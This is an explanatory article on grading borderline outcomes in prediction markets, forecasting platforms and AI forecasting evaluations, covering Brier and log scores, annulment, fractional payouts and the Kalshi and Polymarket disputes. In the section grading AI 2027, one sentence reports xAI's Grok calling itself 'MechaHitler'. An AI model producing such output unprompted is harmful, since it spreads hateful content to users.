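# How borderline outcomes are graded in AI forecasting and preference data

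## Borderline outcomes and the four ways to record them

In February 2026 the rapper Cardi B danced through part of the Super Bowl halftime show, and viewers could not tell whether she was also singing. Two prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out according to what happens, had taken bets on whether she would perform. Cohen reported in *Prop bet chaos as Kalshi calls Cardi B's Super Bowl cameo* (2026) that Kalshi settled at 26 cents for Yes and 74 cents for No, while Polymarket declared Yes and drew a dispute.

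A forecasting question usually takes the form "Will X happen by date Y?" and comes with resolution criteria, the written rules for which events count as which outcome. A resolver (a person, a group, a vote or a program) applies those rules and announces the resolution, the official answer to the question. A scoring rule then turns the forecast and the resolution into a number. Researchers now grade language models' forecasts in the same way, and developers train models on questions that have already resolved.

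How a borderline outcome is graded depends largely on the question's written criteria. Metaculus, a platform where users submit probabilities instead of trading, likens these criteria to a legal contract, since they fix what forecasters have agreed to be graded on. If two careful readers reasonably interpret them differently, one will probably get a poor score through no fault of their own. Polymarket tells traders to read the rules before they trade, because a market's title only describes the question. Metaculus administrators decide how to apply the criteria, except on a few important questions, where a named person or panel decides. Polymarket puts the disputes that are hardest to settle to a vote, but for bets on short-term crypto prices, a program compares two price readings and counts a tie as "Up".

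Graders score a plain Yes as 1 and a plain No as 0, but few questions have outcomes that clear. An outcome is borderline when the available categories do not clearly cover it. The grader still has to record it somehow, and the standing rule for doing so is called a convention. The convention changes which forecast earns the best score.

### What a score rewards

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the recorded outcome y, or (p − y)². Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.7, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 when it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 when it stays dry.

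The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. For the same forecast, it is −ln 0.7 ≈ 0.36 if it rains and −ln 0.3 ≈ 1.20 if it does not. It penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecaster who gives a probability of 0.01 to something that then happens scores 0.98 under the Brier score, close to its maximum of 1, and 4.6 under the logarithmic score, which has no maximum. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025).

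The Brier score came out of weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that grading schemes tempted forecasters into "hedging", that is, into forecasting whatever the scheme paid for instead of what they thought would happen. The paper's worked example has ten occasions, three of them with rain. A forecaster who cannot tell one day from another does best by putting down 0.3 every time, for a score of 0.42; putting down 0.2 every time gives 0.44. The ten actual forecasts, which did distinguish between days, scored 0.19. (Brier added up the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so the original scale runs from 0 to 2. The version above is half of that.)

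A proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is best when forecasters report what they believe. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. Let q be the probability that the forecaster believes and p the one that the forecaster reports. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term on the right does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only when p = q. An untruthful report, whether too high or too low, therefore raises the expected score by (p − q)². The expected logarithmic score, −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), is also lowest at p = q.

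Plausible-looking scores can fail this test. If the penalty is the plain gap between forecast and outcome, without the squaring, a forecaster who believes 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1, and so does better by exaggerating. Waghmare and Ziegel credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of properness, in 1956. Some papers flip the sign of the score, which changes nothing of substance. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) has the forecaster maximize the score, and calls a rule strictly proper if honesty is the only way to reach the maximum.

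Brier's formula assumes that the categories are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, so the outcome is 1 in one category and 0 in the rest. A borderline outcome breaks this assumption. The score can still be calculated, but from whatever the grader records. A proper score therefore rewards honest forecasts of what the grader will record, and it rewards honest forecasts of the event only to the extent that the record matches the event.

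### Where borderline outcomes come from

Metaculus has a separate label for questions whose outcomes nobody can establish because news reports conflict or the expected data source is no longer available.

In other cases the facts are clear, but the question does not cover them. In 2025 Polymarket's users traded over $200 million on whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. Zelenskyy then attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Traders disagreed over whether an outfit without a tie or a matching set was a suit (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026, *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*).

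Questions about AI often have the same gap because so many of them depend on a ranking. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), a study of betting by language models, describes an AI market whose rules did not specify which leaderboard counted. Leaderboards can disagree on any given day, so the answer depended on which one the exchange chose. The study dropped the market and predicts that such contracts will disappear as exchanges mature, which is probably too hopeful. Naming a leaderboard would fix this market, but Metaculus, which reviews questions before publishing them, concedes that even well-crafted questions cannot account for every outcome. One of its questions was whether Facebook would introduce a feature explaining its news feed recommendations before 2026, but Facebook had already introduced one before the question opened.

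An event can also happen in part. In June 2026, a $345 million Polymarket contract on peace with Iran stalled over the word "permanent" because the parties had reached only an interim agreement (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). *Types of specification problems in forecasting* (Gil, 2021) describes a smaller bet, made by two people in 2016, on whether a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly from a cultured animal product for under $100 by the end of 2021. One candidate was a company's test kitchen that at first gave its cultured meat away. It was unclear whether a test kitchen counted as a restaurant and whether giving food away counted as selling it. The bettors needed an arbiter, who was still uncertain of the answer after ruling.

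Sometimes people try to resolve a question too early. UMA's *Polymarket* is a guide for people who check proposed resolutions on UMA, the blockchain protocol that Polymarket uses to settle its questions. It gives the example of a basketball game on January 6 for which a request to settle arrives on January 5. Voters should return a special "too early" value. If the question is instead whether the weather was nice on January 6, which no amount of waiting will answer, voters should return "too early" on January 5 and "cannot be determined" on January 7. Only "cannot be determined" settles the question. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) explains that "too early" restarts the resolution process, and that the ordinary final values are Yes, No and 50–50.

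The last cause is a tie in preference data. Developers of language models show annotators two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use these judgments to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then use the reward model to train another model. An annotator who finds neither answer better reports a tie, but a data format that allows only "A wins" and "B wins" cannot record it.

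Real cases mix these causes. In Cardi B's case, viewers could not tell whether she sang, and the contracts left room to argue about whether dancing and mouthing the words was a performance. *It's Not on the House*, by the law firm Steptoe, points out that a yes-or-no format can hide doubt about a contract's wording from the people placing bets.

Wen and colleagues infer that disputes on Polymarket arise mainly from developments in the world, such as conflicting reports and late official confirmation, rather than from bad wording. They gave four language models the rules of 549 disputed events and 549 undisputed ones, and asked which would end in dispute. The best model was right 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This result only weakly supports the inference, because a model can miss a word that later causes a dispute. The word "suit", for example, seemed clear until people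 disagreed about whether Zelenskyy had worn one to a summit.

Whatever the cause, a borderline outcome makes skill harder to measure. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) discusses a market on Iran in which traders pushed the price of Yes almost to zero because they agreed that a rescue operation involving an F-15E fighter jet did not meet the criteria. The market resolved Yes. A statistical test of trading skill then classed traders who had bought No as unskilled losers, although they had responded sensibly to public information about an unclear rule. They had misjudged how the resolver would decide, and the test could not separate that error from misjudging the event.

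### The four conventions

**Forced resolution** records a borderline outcome as Yes or No. UMA's voters resolved the question about Zelenskyy's jacket as No. A rule can also force the answer in advance. Polymarket's contract on which company will have the best AI model at the end of 2026 breaks a persistent tie by alphabetical order, so Google would beat xAI, according to the copy of the rules in Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*. Forcing gives every question an answer and every forecaster a score. But Gil argues that when the resolver is hard to predict, forecasters must spend their effort on predicting the resolver instead of the event.

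Forced resolution is easy to confuse with strictly applying a clear but badly chosen rule. Gil describes a contract on a North Korean missile test that required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. The launch took place, the department declined to confirm the specifics, and the exchange recorded No. Traders were understandably furious, but the criteria did cover the case, even though nobody had wanted that result.

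A **fractional outcome** is a number between 0 and 1. UMA's default for "cannot be determined" is 0.5, and a grader who records every in-between case as 0.5 is using midpoint coding. Other graders pick the number case by case. Kalshi's 26 cents for Cardi B was the last price before Kalshi paused trading. *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, a guide for people who create markets, recommends a judgment call. If an event more or less happened, the creator can count it as 75% Yes and pay out accordingly.

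**Annulment** removes the question from scoring or refunds the trades. Metaculus labels unscored questions Ambiguous when the facts are unclear and Annulled when the question itself is unclear. Annulment spares forecasters an arbitrary grade, but it also discards their work, and Gil notes that this prospect discourages people from forecasting.

The remaining option is an **added category**, which makes the borderline case a separate outcome. Augur, a prediction market on the Ethereum blockchain, lets traders buy shares in "Invalid" alongside the ordinary outcomes. If a market's terms or result prove ambiguous, each Invalid share pays one DAI, a cryptocurrency built to track the US dollar, and all other shares pay nothing, according to Augur's *Trading FAQ*. Traders can buy Invalid shares to insure themselves against a badly written question, and others can use the price of those shares to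 spot one. However, the design can make it profitable to write bad questions on purpose. Gil reports that scammers profited from creating invalid markets on an early version of Augur. In preference data, the added category is a third button, "tie".

### One belief, four best forecasts

Suppose a forecaster considers some question and believes that a clear Yes has probability 0.30, a clear No 0.50, and a borderline case 0.20. The platform accepts a single number, the probability of Yes. The number with the best expected Brier score depends on the convention:

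| What the grader does with a borderline case | Convention | Best forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Counts it as No | Forced resolution | 0.30 |
| Removes the question from scoring | Annulment | 0.375 |
| Records it as 0.5 | Fractional outcome (midpoint coding) | 0.40 |
| Counts it as Yes | Forced resolution | 0.50 |

The forecaster has the same beliefs about the world in every row. A forecaster who reports 0.30, expecting borderline cases to count as No, and then meets a grader who counts them as Yes, incurs an expected penalty of (0.30 − 0.50)² = 0.04 on top of the 0.25 that nobody with these beliefs could avoid. A penalty of this size can affect comparisons between forecasting methods. For questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.107 for its most sophisticated way of combining users' forecasts and 0.108 for its simpler one. A penalty of 0.04 on one question in forty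 would add 0.001 to the average score, which is the whole difference between the two.

If borderline outcomes have their own category, the forecaster directly enters probabilities for Yes, No and borderline. Brier's original formula can grade three probabilities as easily as two. The single-number conventions lose the separate probabilities. A forecast of 0.40 could come from someone who gives a clear Yes 0.40 and rules out a borderline outcome, or from someone who expects midpoint coding and gives Yes 0.30, No 0.50 and borderline 0.20.

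## Recording an in-between outcome as a fraction

A grader who can record any number from 0 to 1 doesn't have to grade a half-finished event as Yes or No. This changes what a forecast means, because the best number to submit is now the average outcome the forecaster expects the grader to record, which can differ from the chance of Yes.

### The best forecast is the expected outcome

Let y be the recorded outcome, now anywhere between 0 and 1, and let m be its expected value in the forecaster's judgment. The expected Brier score of a forecast p is

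E[(p − y)²] = (p − m)² + Var(y).

Var(y), the variance, is the expected squared distance between the outcome and m. It does not depend on the forecast, so the forecaster can change only the first term, which is zero when p = m. If the outcome can only be 0 or 1, m is the chance of Yes.

The logarithmic score needs an extension first, because a forecaster who submits a single number has given no probability to "half". The natural extension weights the Yes score and the No score by the outcome:

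−y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p).

An outcome of 0.75 then counts as three quarters of a Yes and one quarter of a No. Since y appears only as a multiplier, taking the expected value replaces y with m. The result is the expected score on an ordinary question whose chance of Yes is m, so the best forecast is again p = m.

The forecaster in the running example assigns a probability of 0.30 to a clear Yes and 0.20 to a borderline case, so the expected outcome under midpoint coding is 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.40. Submitting 0.30, the chance of a clear Yes, instead of 0.40 would add 0.01 to the expected Brier score.

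Midpoint coding pulls every forecast towards one half, and a short formula gives the amount. Let b be the chance of a borderline outcome, and let q be the best forecast if the grader annulled borderline cases, which is the chance of Yes among clear outcomes. A clear Yes then has probability (1 − b)q, and

best forecast = (1 − b)q + b/2.

In the example, q is 0.30/0.80 = 0.375, and the formula gives 0.80 × 0.375 + 0.10 = 0.40, as before. When b is 0.20, the formula moves every forecast one fifth of the way to 0.5, so 0.95 becomes 0.86. Someone who is certain that any clear result will be Yes should still forecast only 0.90.

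Ignoring the chance of a fractional outcome hurts confident forecasters most. Submitting 0.375 instead of 0.40 worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0006, while submitting 0.95 instead of 0.86 worsens it by 0.008 and the expected logarithmic score by about 0.06.

The convention also affects calibration checks, which compare forecasts with how often things happened. If a forecaster gives 0.86 on many such questions, 76% would come out Yes, 4% No and 20% borderline. With borderline outcomes recorded as 0.5, the average recorded outcome is also 0.86, so the forecaster is calibrated to the grader's records. An analyst who counted only the Yeses would compare 0.86 with 76% and call the forecaster overconfident.

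If the grader chooses another value v for borderline cases, the best forecast becomes (1 − b)q + bv, and forecasts move towards v instead. The forecaster then has to predict both the event and the value the grader will choose.

### Two ways to score a half

A grader who has settled on 0.5 can still turn it into a Brier score in two ways. One is to put 0.5 into the formula, which gives (p − 0.5)². The other is to work out the score for Yes and the score for No and average them:

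½(1 − p)² + ½p² = (p − 0.5)² + 0.25.

The two scores differ by 0.25 whatever the forecast (or by y(1 − y) for a general outcome y). The best forecast is therefore the same under both, and so is the gap between the scores of two people who forecast the same questions.

The choice of method affects comparisons between average scores from different sets of questions. If a fifth of the questions in a set are borderline, the second method raises the average by 0.05 for the same forecasts. This also changes percentage comparisons. A forecaster who averages 0.10 has half the error of a rival who averages 0.20, but adding 0.05 to both gives 0.15 and 0.25, so the first forecaster now has three fifths of the rival's error.

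A practical advantage of the second method is that someone who answers 0.5 to everything scores 0.25 on every question, borderline or not, so 0.25 keeps its usual meaning as the score of a forecaster who knows nothing. Under the first method, that person gets a perfect zero on each borderline question, so a set with many of them makes cautious forecasters look better than they are. The extended logarithmic score is like the second method in that an answer of 0.5 scores ln 2, about 0.69, whatever the outcome. A published average over fractional outcomes is hard to interpret unless the grader says which method produced it and how many outcomes were borderline.

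### What a single number cannot express

Suppose one forecaster thinks a treaty is equally likely to take full effect or collapse, with nothing in between. Another is certain that the parties will carry out half of it. Under midpoint coding, both should submit 0.5, so they will get the same score whatever happens and whichever scoring formula is used.

The remedy is to ask forecasters for separate probabilities of No, borderline and Yes. Brier's original formula then gives the two forecasters different scores, but it ignores the order of the categories, so someone who was certain of Yes scores 2 whether the treaty collapses or half succeeds.

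The ranked probability score takes the order of the outcomes into account. It uses cumulative probabilities, which here are the probability of "No" and the probability of "No or borderline". It compares each with 1 if that result occurred and 0 if it did not, then adds the squared differences. Someone who was certain of Yes now scores 1 if the outcome is borderline and 2 if it is No. Both scores are proper, and lower is better in both.

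| Forecast | Score | Outcome No | Outcome borderline | Outcome Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds of Yes and No | One number, (p − y)² | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Certain to be half true | One number, (p − y)² | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Even odds of Yes and No | Three-category Brier | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Certain to be half true | Three-category Brier | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Even odds of Yes and No | Ranked probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
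| Certain to be half true | Ranked probability | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Three-way questions have a long history in forecasting research. The political scientist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting experts' predictions for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, writes that the experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing strength, keeping its position or gaining strength. Another example split economic growth into below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, and above 3.25%. A middle category like this one has definite edges, but a grader who adds "partly happened" must decide where "partly" stops and Yes begins.

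Forecasters can sometimes predict the quantity itself. Metaculus has no fractional resolution for yes-or-no questions, but it lets users forecast across a range of numbers or dates. If a question specifies a day but no time, it resolves to noon UTC. This is a mild form of midpoint coding, and it could matter only for questions that span a few days.

### Fractional payouts in prediction markets

A prediction-market share that pays $1 if the answer is Yes should trade near its expected payout, ignoring fees, traders' appetite for risk and the cost of tying up money. When Polymarket resolves a question 50–50, Yes and No shares each pay 50 cents. The price of a Yes share should therefore be close to the chance of Yes plus half the chance of a 50–50 resolution, which is the same value that midpoint coding gives, in dollars.

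When an event is unlikely, most of a Yes share's value can come from the chance of a 50–50 resolution. If a clear Yes has a 1% chance and a 50–50 resolution has a 4% chance, a Yes share is worth 3 cents. Someone who took that price as the probability of the event would overstate it threefold.

Manifold, a site where users bet play money on questions written by other users, lets a question resolve to any percentage, so traders have to guess what its creator will consider "75% Yes". *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* calls resolving to a percentage "pretty exquisitely fair" if the percentage reflects what happened. That is true for the person holding the share, but the practice makes the price harder for anyone else to interpret.

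Kalshi can also choose the fraction. In November 2024, it filed an amendment to Rule 6.3 of its rulebook with its US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Under the amended rule, when Kalshi cannot determine an outcome because of missing data or some other contingency, it sets a "fair payout allocation" between the two sides. Individual contracts can be more specific. Under Kalshi's golf terms, if a golfer withdraws before teeing off, the market settles at the "last fair price", which Kalshi determines at its sole discretion.

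A price is an odd thing to use as an outcome. Kalshi's 26 cents for Cardi B was the value traders had put on a Yes share, not a measure of how much of a performance had taken place. Some AI forecasting benchmarks also grade forecasts against a market price while a question is still open.

#### The contract on Iran's supreme leader

The weaknesses of settling at a price became obvious in early 2026. In January, Kalshi listed a contract titled "Ali Khamenei out as Supreme Leader?" A reader who saw only the title would expect Khamenei's death to mean Yes. But under the terms quoted by InGame, if Khamenei left office "solely because they have died", Kalshi would base the payout on the last traded price before the death. Kalshi could choose another value if it found that price unfair.

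On February 28, news outlets reported that Khamenei had died in an attack. Many holders of Yes shares expected a dollar per share. Kalshi instead paused trading and settled at the last price before the death, according to Breen in *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*. Its chief executive, Tarek Mansour, pointed out that the published rules had contained this provision from the start. The company refunded fees and net losses, and Mansour said no trader had lost money, though some traders posted what they said was evidence of losses.

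Even people who had read the wording could disagree about what it meant. MEXC reports that the filed terms used the last price before the death, while the market page used the last price before "confirmed reporting of death". Mansour put the relevant price at 1:14 a.m. Eastern time, but trading continued until about 2:59 p.m., so for almost 14 hours people traded shares whose payout was arguably already fixed. Kalshi admitted that earlier wording was "grammatically ambiguous".

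Finance Magnates' *‘Khamenei Out’ Market Becomes Legal Headache for Kalshi* reported that a law firm had begun looking into a possible class action. In the resulting lawsuit, *Risch v. KalshiEX LLC*, the plaintiffs argue that Kalshi's disclosures led users to believe that death would count as leaving office, according to The CCPress, relaying Bloomberg Law.

Other exchanges recorded the same death differently because their contracts differed. Breen notes that Gemini had asked whether Khamenei would remain leader through various dates, and resolved those contracts No. PredictIt had asked whether he would vacate the office by May 1, and resolved Yes. On Polymarket, death counted as being out of office, but traders disputed whether credible reports had reached a consensus by the February 28 deadline. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei’s Time of Death Debated* (2026) reports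 that users had wagered over $115 million there and were still waiting for payment on March 3.

Kalshi then moved the provision from individual contracts into its rulebook. The new Rule 6.3(e), which took effect on March 17, 2026, covers any contract whose main subject is a person. PredictionDesk's *Kalshi puts death in the fine print* describes how such a contract settles if the person dies. It settles at the last price before the death. If the events leading to the death had already distorted that price, Kalshi can use the last price before traders knew of those events or could reasonably anticipate them. If no traded price is fair, a committee chooses a price, and its decision is final.

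#### What the price meant

Suppose traders thought that Khamenei had a 6% chance of leaving office alive before the deadline and a 25% chance of dying in office first. A trader who believed that death paid $1 would value a Yes share at 31 cents. A trader who had read the terms would reason differently, because in the event of death the share pays roughly its own price. Writing x for that price, a for the chance of leaving alive and d for the chance of dying in office,

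x = a + dx, so x = a/(1 − d).

This comes to 8 cents, which is the chance that Khamenei would leave office given that he did not die in office. It is also the best forecast if the grader annuls the question on a death, so settling at the last price gives traders much the same target as annulment does. The payouts differ, because annulment refunds everyone, while price settlement leaves traders with whatever they had gained or lost by then. If some traders had read the terms and others had not, the price would be somewhere between 8 and 31 cents and would measure neither probability.

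The calculation assumes that the price stays fairly steady until the death, and it fails when death is nearly certain. As a approaches 0 and d approaches 1, the equation becomes x = x, which any price satisfies. If the last trade sets the payout and everyone expects the death, a trader will pay 60 cents for a share as long as the next trader will pay 61. Kalshi can address this problem by going back to an earlier price, but it must then judge when the news began to distort trading.

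Manifold's guide describes a related problem. Someone deciding whether to buy a virtual reality headset creates a market on whether they would be happy with it, and promises to settle it at the market price if they do not buy. A trader with enough money could push the price down to 1%, which would discourage the purchase and so make 1% the official outcome. According to the guide, people probably wouldn't try this, because the market's creator might buy the headset anyway and like it, and the trader would then lose heavily. That risk offers some protection on a site that uses play money, but it would be less reassuring with large sums at stake.

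### Letting a group of reports set the fraction

A fraction can also come from a group of arbiters rather than from an exchange or a price. Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock (2016) propose a market that works this way in *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets*. Each arbiter independently reports Yes or No, and each Yes share pays the fraction who reported Yes. If seven out of ten do so, a Yes share pays 70 cents. Traders are therefore openly betting on what the arbiters will report.

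Averaging the arbiters' reports produces an outcome for any question, however badly worded. It also limits what one dishonest arbiter can do. Under a majority vote, a single changed report can move the payout on each share from nothing to $1 if the vote is close enough. With ten arbiters and an averaged outcome, one changed report moves the payout by 10 cents. An arbiter holding 1,000 shares could then gain $100 by lying, compared with $1,000 if theirs were the deciding vote under majority rule.

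A hundred dollars could still tempt an arbiter to lie, so the design uses trading fees to pay arbiters for honesty. It pairs each arbiter with another at random and pays them only if their reports match. Matching on the less expected answer pays more, because otherwise arbiters could just report whichever answer had the higher market price. If the market closes at 0.89, two matching Yes reports earn 0.11 units each, and two matching No reports earn 0.89 each.

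Freeman and colleagues found a flaw in this payment scheme, which they took from earlier work. Their example is a market on whether the Democratic presidential candidate leads in the polls. Ten percent of arbiters read only conservative news, which always puts the Republican ahead, and another 10% read only liberal news, which always puts the Democrat ahead. An arbiter who reads a moderate source and sees the Democrat ahead can expect at most 90% of the others to agree. That arbiter then earns 0.90 × 0.11 = 0.099 on average for honestly reporting Yes, and 0.10 × 0.89 = 0.089 for falsely reporting No. The difference is only 0.01, so a modest bet on No would outweigh it.

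An arbiter who sees the Republican ahead has a much stronger reason to be honest. If that arbiter now expects only 10% of the others to report Yes, honesty is worth an extra 0.79. The paper evens this out by replacing the market price in the payment formula with the midpoint of the two expectations, 0.9 and 0.1. Honesty is then worth an extra 0.40 to either arbiter.

The scheme is weak on borderline outcomes because it relies on one arbiter's impression being a good guide to another's. This is a reasonable assumption for a question like who won a basketball championship, but much less so for another of the paper's examples, whether a candidate will tell a lie in a televised debate. The weaker the connection between arbiters' impressions, the larger the payments needed to keep them honest, so the questions that most need a fraction are also the most expensive to settle. The paper's guarantee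 of honesty also depends on capping how much each arbiter has at stake.

A 70-cent payout has the same ambiguity as any other single number. Seven of the ten arbiters may have said Yes because most of the event happened, or because all of it happened and the other three read unreliable news.

### Near misses in published predictions

People who publish lists of predictions often give no probabilities, so a grader can only mark each prediction right, wrong or somewhere in between, and report a hit rate. The middle marks matter a lot, partly because forecasters tend to see their own misses as near misses.

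Tetlock's experts constantly made excuses when events went against them. A chapter review by CXO Advisory lists these excuses: they got the timing wrong, it was a close call, or they had bad luck. *Expert Political Judgment* recalculates the experts' scores to test how much such excuses could matter. Its fuzzy-set adjustments give partial credit for outcomes that experts say nearly happened or may still happen. Its controversy adjustments allow for disagreement about what did happen.

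Partial credit is useful for checking whether a conclusion holds under generous grading. Making it a standing rule would be risky, because forecasters ask for it only in their own favor. Suppose a grader moves the outcome 0.2 towards the forecaster's side after every miss. For someone who believes 0.7, a No would be recorded as 0.2, so they should submit the expected recorded outcome, 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76. By the same reasoning, someone who believes 0.3 should submit 0.24. This rule pushes forecasts away from one half, whereas midpoint coding pulls them towards it. A grader can avoid the problem by setting the fraction without looking at the forecast.

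Using several outside graders is another safeguard. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) asked volunteers to grade 172 predictions about 2009 from the inventor Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. Of the assessments by nine volunteers, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through a volunteering site, was harsher, with 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Kurzweil's own count was 102 correct out of 108, or 127 out of 147 in another version.

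The first group's hit rate is 48% whether the undecided assessments are dropped or counted as half a hit. For the second group, dropping them gives 34%, and counting them as half gives 36% or 37%, depending on rounding. The hit rate here depends far more on the choice of grader than on the choice of convention.

The convention mattered more when Armstrong repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. Slashdot gives the results from 34 assessors: 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% cannot decide, 15% weakly false and 52% false. Counting only "true" gives a hit rate of 12%. Including "weakly true" doubles it to 24%, and also dropping the undecided assessments raises it to 26%. Spacing the five grades evenly from 1 down to 0 gives about 29%. This treats "cannot decide" as half true, although an assessor may have chosen it for a prediction that was fully true or fully false but hard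 to check.

Armstrong instructed assessors to judge dates by how the prediction was worded. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* gives the example of a prediction of a major pandemic "in 2018", which assessors should mark false or weakly false, whereas they should mark "around 2018" true or weakly true. Assessors were also to ignore how obvious a prediction was, so "People will breathe oxygen" would count as a full success.

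Dividing a passage into separate predictions can also produce a fraction. One of Kurzweil's passages about 2009 predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. These are two predictions in Armstrong's list, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so the passage earned half credit even though nobody gave it a middle grade.

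#### Measuring pace instead of right and wrong

Many of the predictions in "AI 2027", a detailed scenario of AI progress published in April 2025, were numbers on a timeline, so grading them required a different approach. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall, the group estimated that the quantitative measures progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace.

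Recording a fraction keeps information that Yes and No would lose. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted rise. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June. A strict grader would mark both predictions as misses, though the valuation was only four months late and the benchmark score had risen much less than predicted. Revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

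A pace is not a fractional outcome in the earlier sense, since it can exceed 1 and nobody attached a probability to it. The pace also depends on how the grader combines the measures. Averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%, while averaging the 15 individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%. The group averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, and it did not want that topic to count for nearly half of the result. That is a sensible reason, but averaging the individual predictions would make the scenario look noticeably better.

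The group's later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to roughly 70–90%, but it used a different set of predictions. The group removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 computing ones, and left out a prediction about the largest Chinese company's computing budget for lack of data. The increase therefore can't be attributed only to events catching up with the predictions.

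Some of the scenario's claims could not be given a number. One was that there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023–2024, in which chatbots behaved alarmingly without users prompting them to. In 2025, xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The AI Futures Project considered this a possible counterexample but could not say how far it counted, because users had prompted part of the behavior.

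#### One record under three conventions

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, publishes a table that makes it easy to calculate the effect of a middle category. The report makes about ten predictions each year and grades them the next year as hits, partials or misses. A partial is a prediction that was right in direction but failed a specific condition, such as the right event at the wrong size or the right trend through the wrong company. One prediction was that opposition to data centers would affect the 2026 US elections. The opposition became a campaign issue, but the prediction had also called for an effect on the results, so the report graded it a partial.

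The table below recalculates the hit rate for four of the eight years and for the whole record.

| Year of forecast | Hits | Partials | Misses | Partials as misses | Partials dropped | Partials as 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 38% | 43% | 44% |
| 2019 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 80% | 75% |
| 2024 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 63% | 60% |
| 2025 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 40% | 45% |
| All, 2018–2025 | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 59% | 57% |

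The last two columns follow the shrinkage formula. Partials make up 19% of the whole record, so giving them half credit moves the 59% hit rate 19% of the way towards 50%, to 57%. Half credit lowers the rate for years above 50% and raises it for years below. It can also change the order of the years, since 2018 ranks above 2025 if the grader drops partials but narrowly below it if they count as half.

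The convention affects the score for the 2025 forecasts most because five of the ten were partials, compared with 8 of the 59 made in earlier years. Regrading those five as misses would cut the year's score from 45% to 20%. The authors grade their own predictions, publish a reason for every verdict, and advise readers to treat partials "with appropriate suspicion".

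## Annulling a question

A grader can leave a borderline question unscored instead of choosing a fraction. The best forecast then depends only on the cases the grader scores.

### Why Metaculus leaves questions unscored

Until April 2023, Metaculus had a single label, Ambiguous, for every question it could not otherwise resolve. It then added Annulled for unclear questions and kept Ambiguous for unclear facts. Either label ends forecasting on the question. Metaculus annulled *When will Ukrainian ground forces enter Russia?* on May 30, 2023, an early use of the new label (casens, 2022).

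A question can go unscored when there is no clear consensus on the facts. Metaculus' *Will Russian troops enter Kyiv, Ukraine before December 31, 2022?* required at least 100 troops to enter. Some clearly had, and probably more than 100, but administrators found no evidence good enough to settle the number, so the question, which had 760 forecasters, resolved Ambiguous.

Other questions are underspecified. One was about when a fusion reactor would reach "ignition", a word whose meaning varies with the researchers, the fusion method and what counts as energy input and output. Another was whether Russia would order a general mobilization by January 1, 2023. Russia ordered a partial one, which the criteria did not adequately cover.

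Events can also overturn an assumption that the question's author never wrote down. The question about Facebook's news feed feature, for example, assumed that the feature did not exist yet.

The last main reason is that one outcome can be much harder to establish than the other. Metaculus' *Will any prediction market cause users to lose at least $1M* (2020) covered losses from hacking, scams and incorrect resolutions before 2023. One credible report would have been enough to resolve it as Yes. To resolve it as No, administrators would have had to do what Metaculus calls "an absurd amount of research" or assume that there were no unreported losses of that size. They did neither and left the question unscored.

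### What annulment rewards

If the grader annuls a question, the forecaster's number makes no difference to the score. The forecaster should therefore ignore those cases and report the chance of Yes among the rest:

best forecast = P(Yes and scored) / P(scored).

In the running example, this is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.50) = 0.375. The result holds for any proper scoring rule, and also for other items that graders drop, such as unclear questions in an AI benchmark or ties in preference data.

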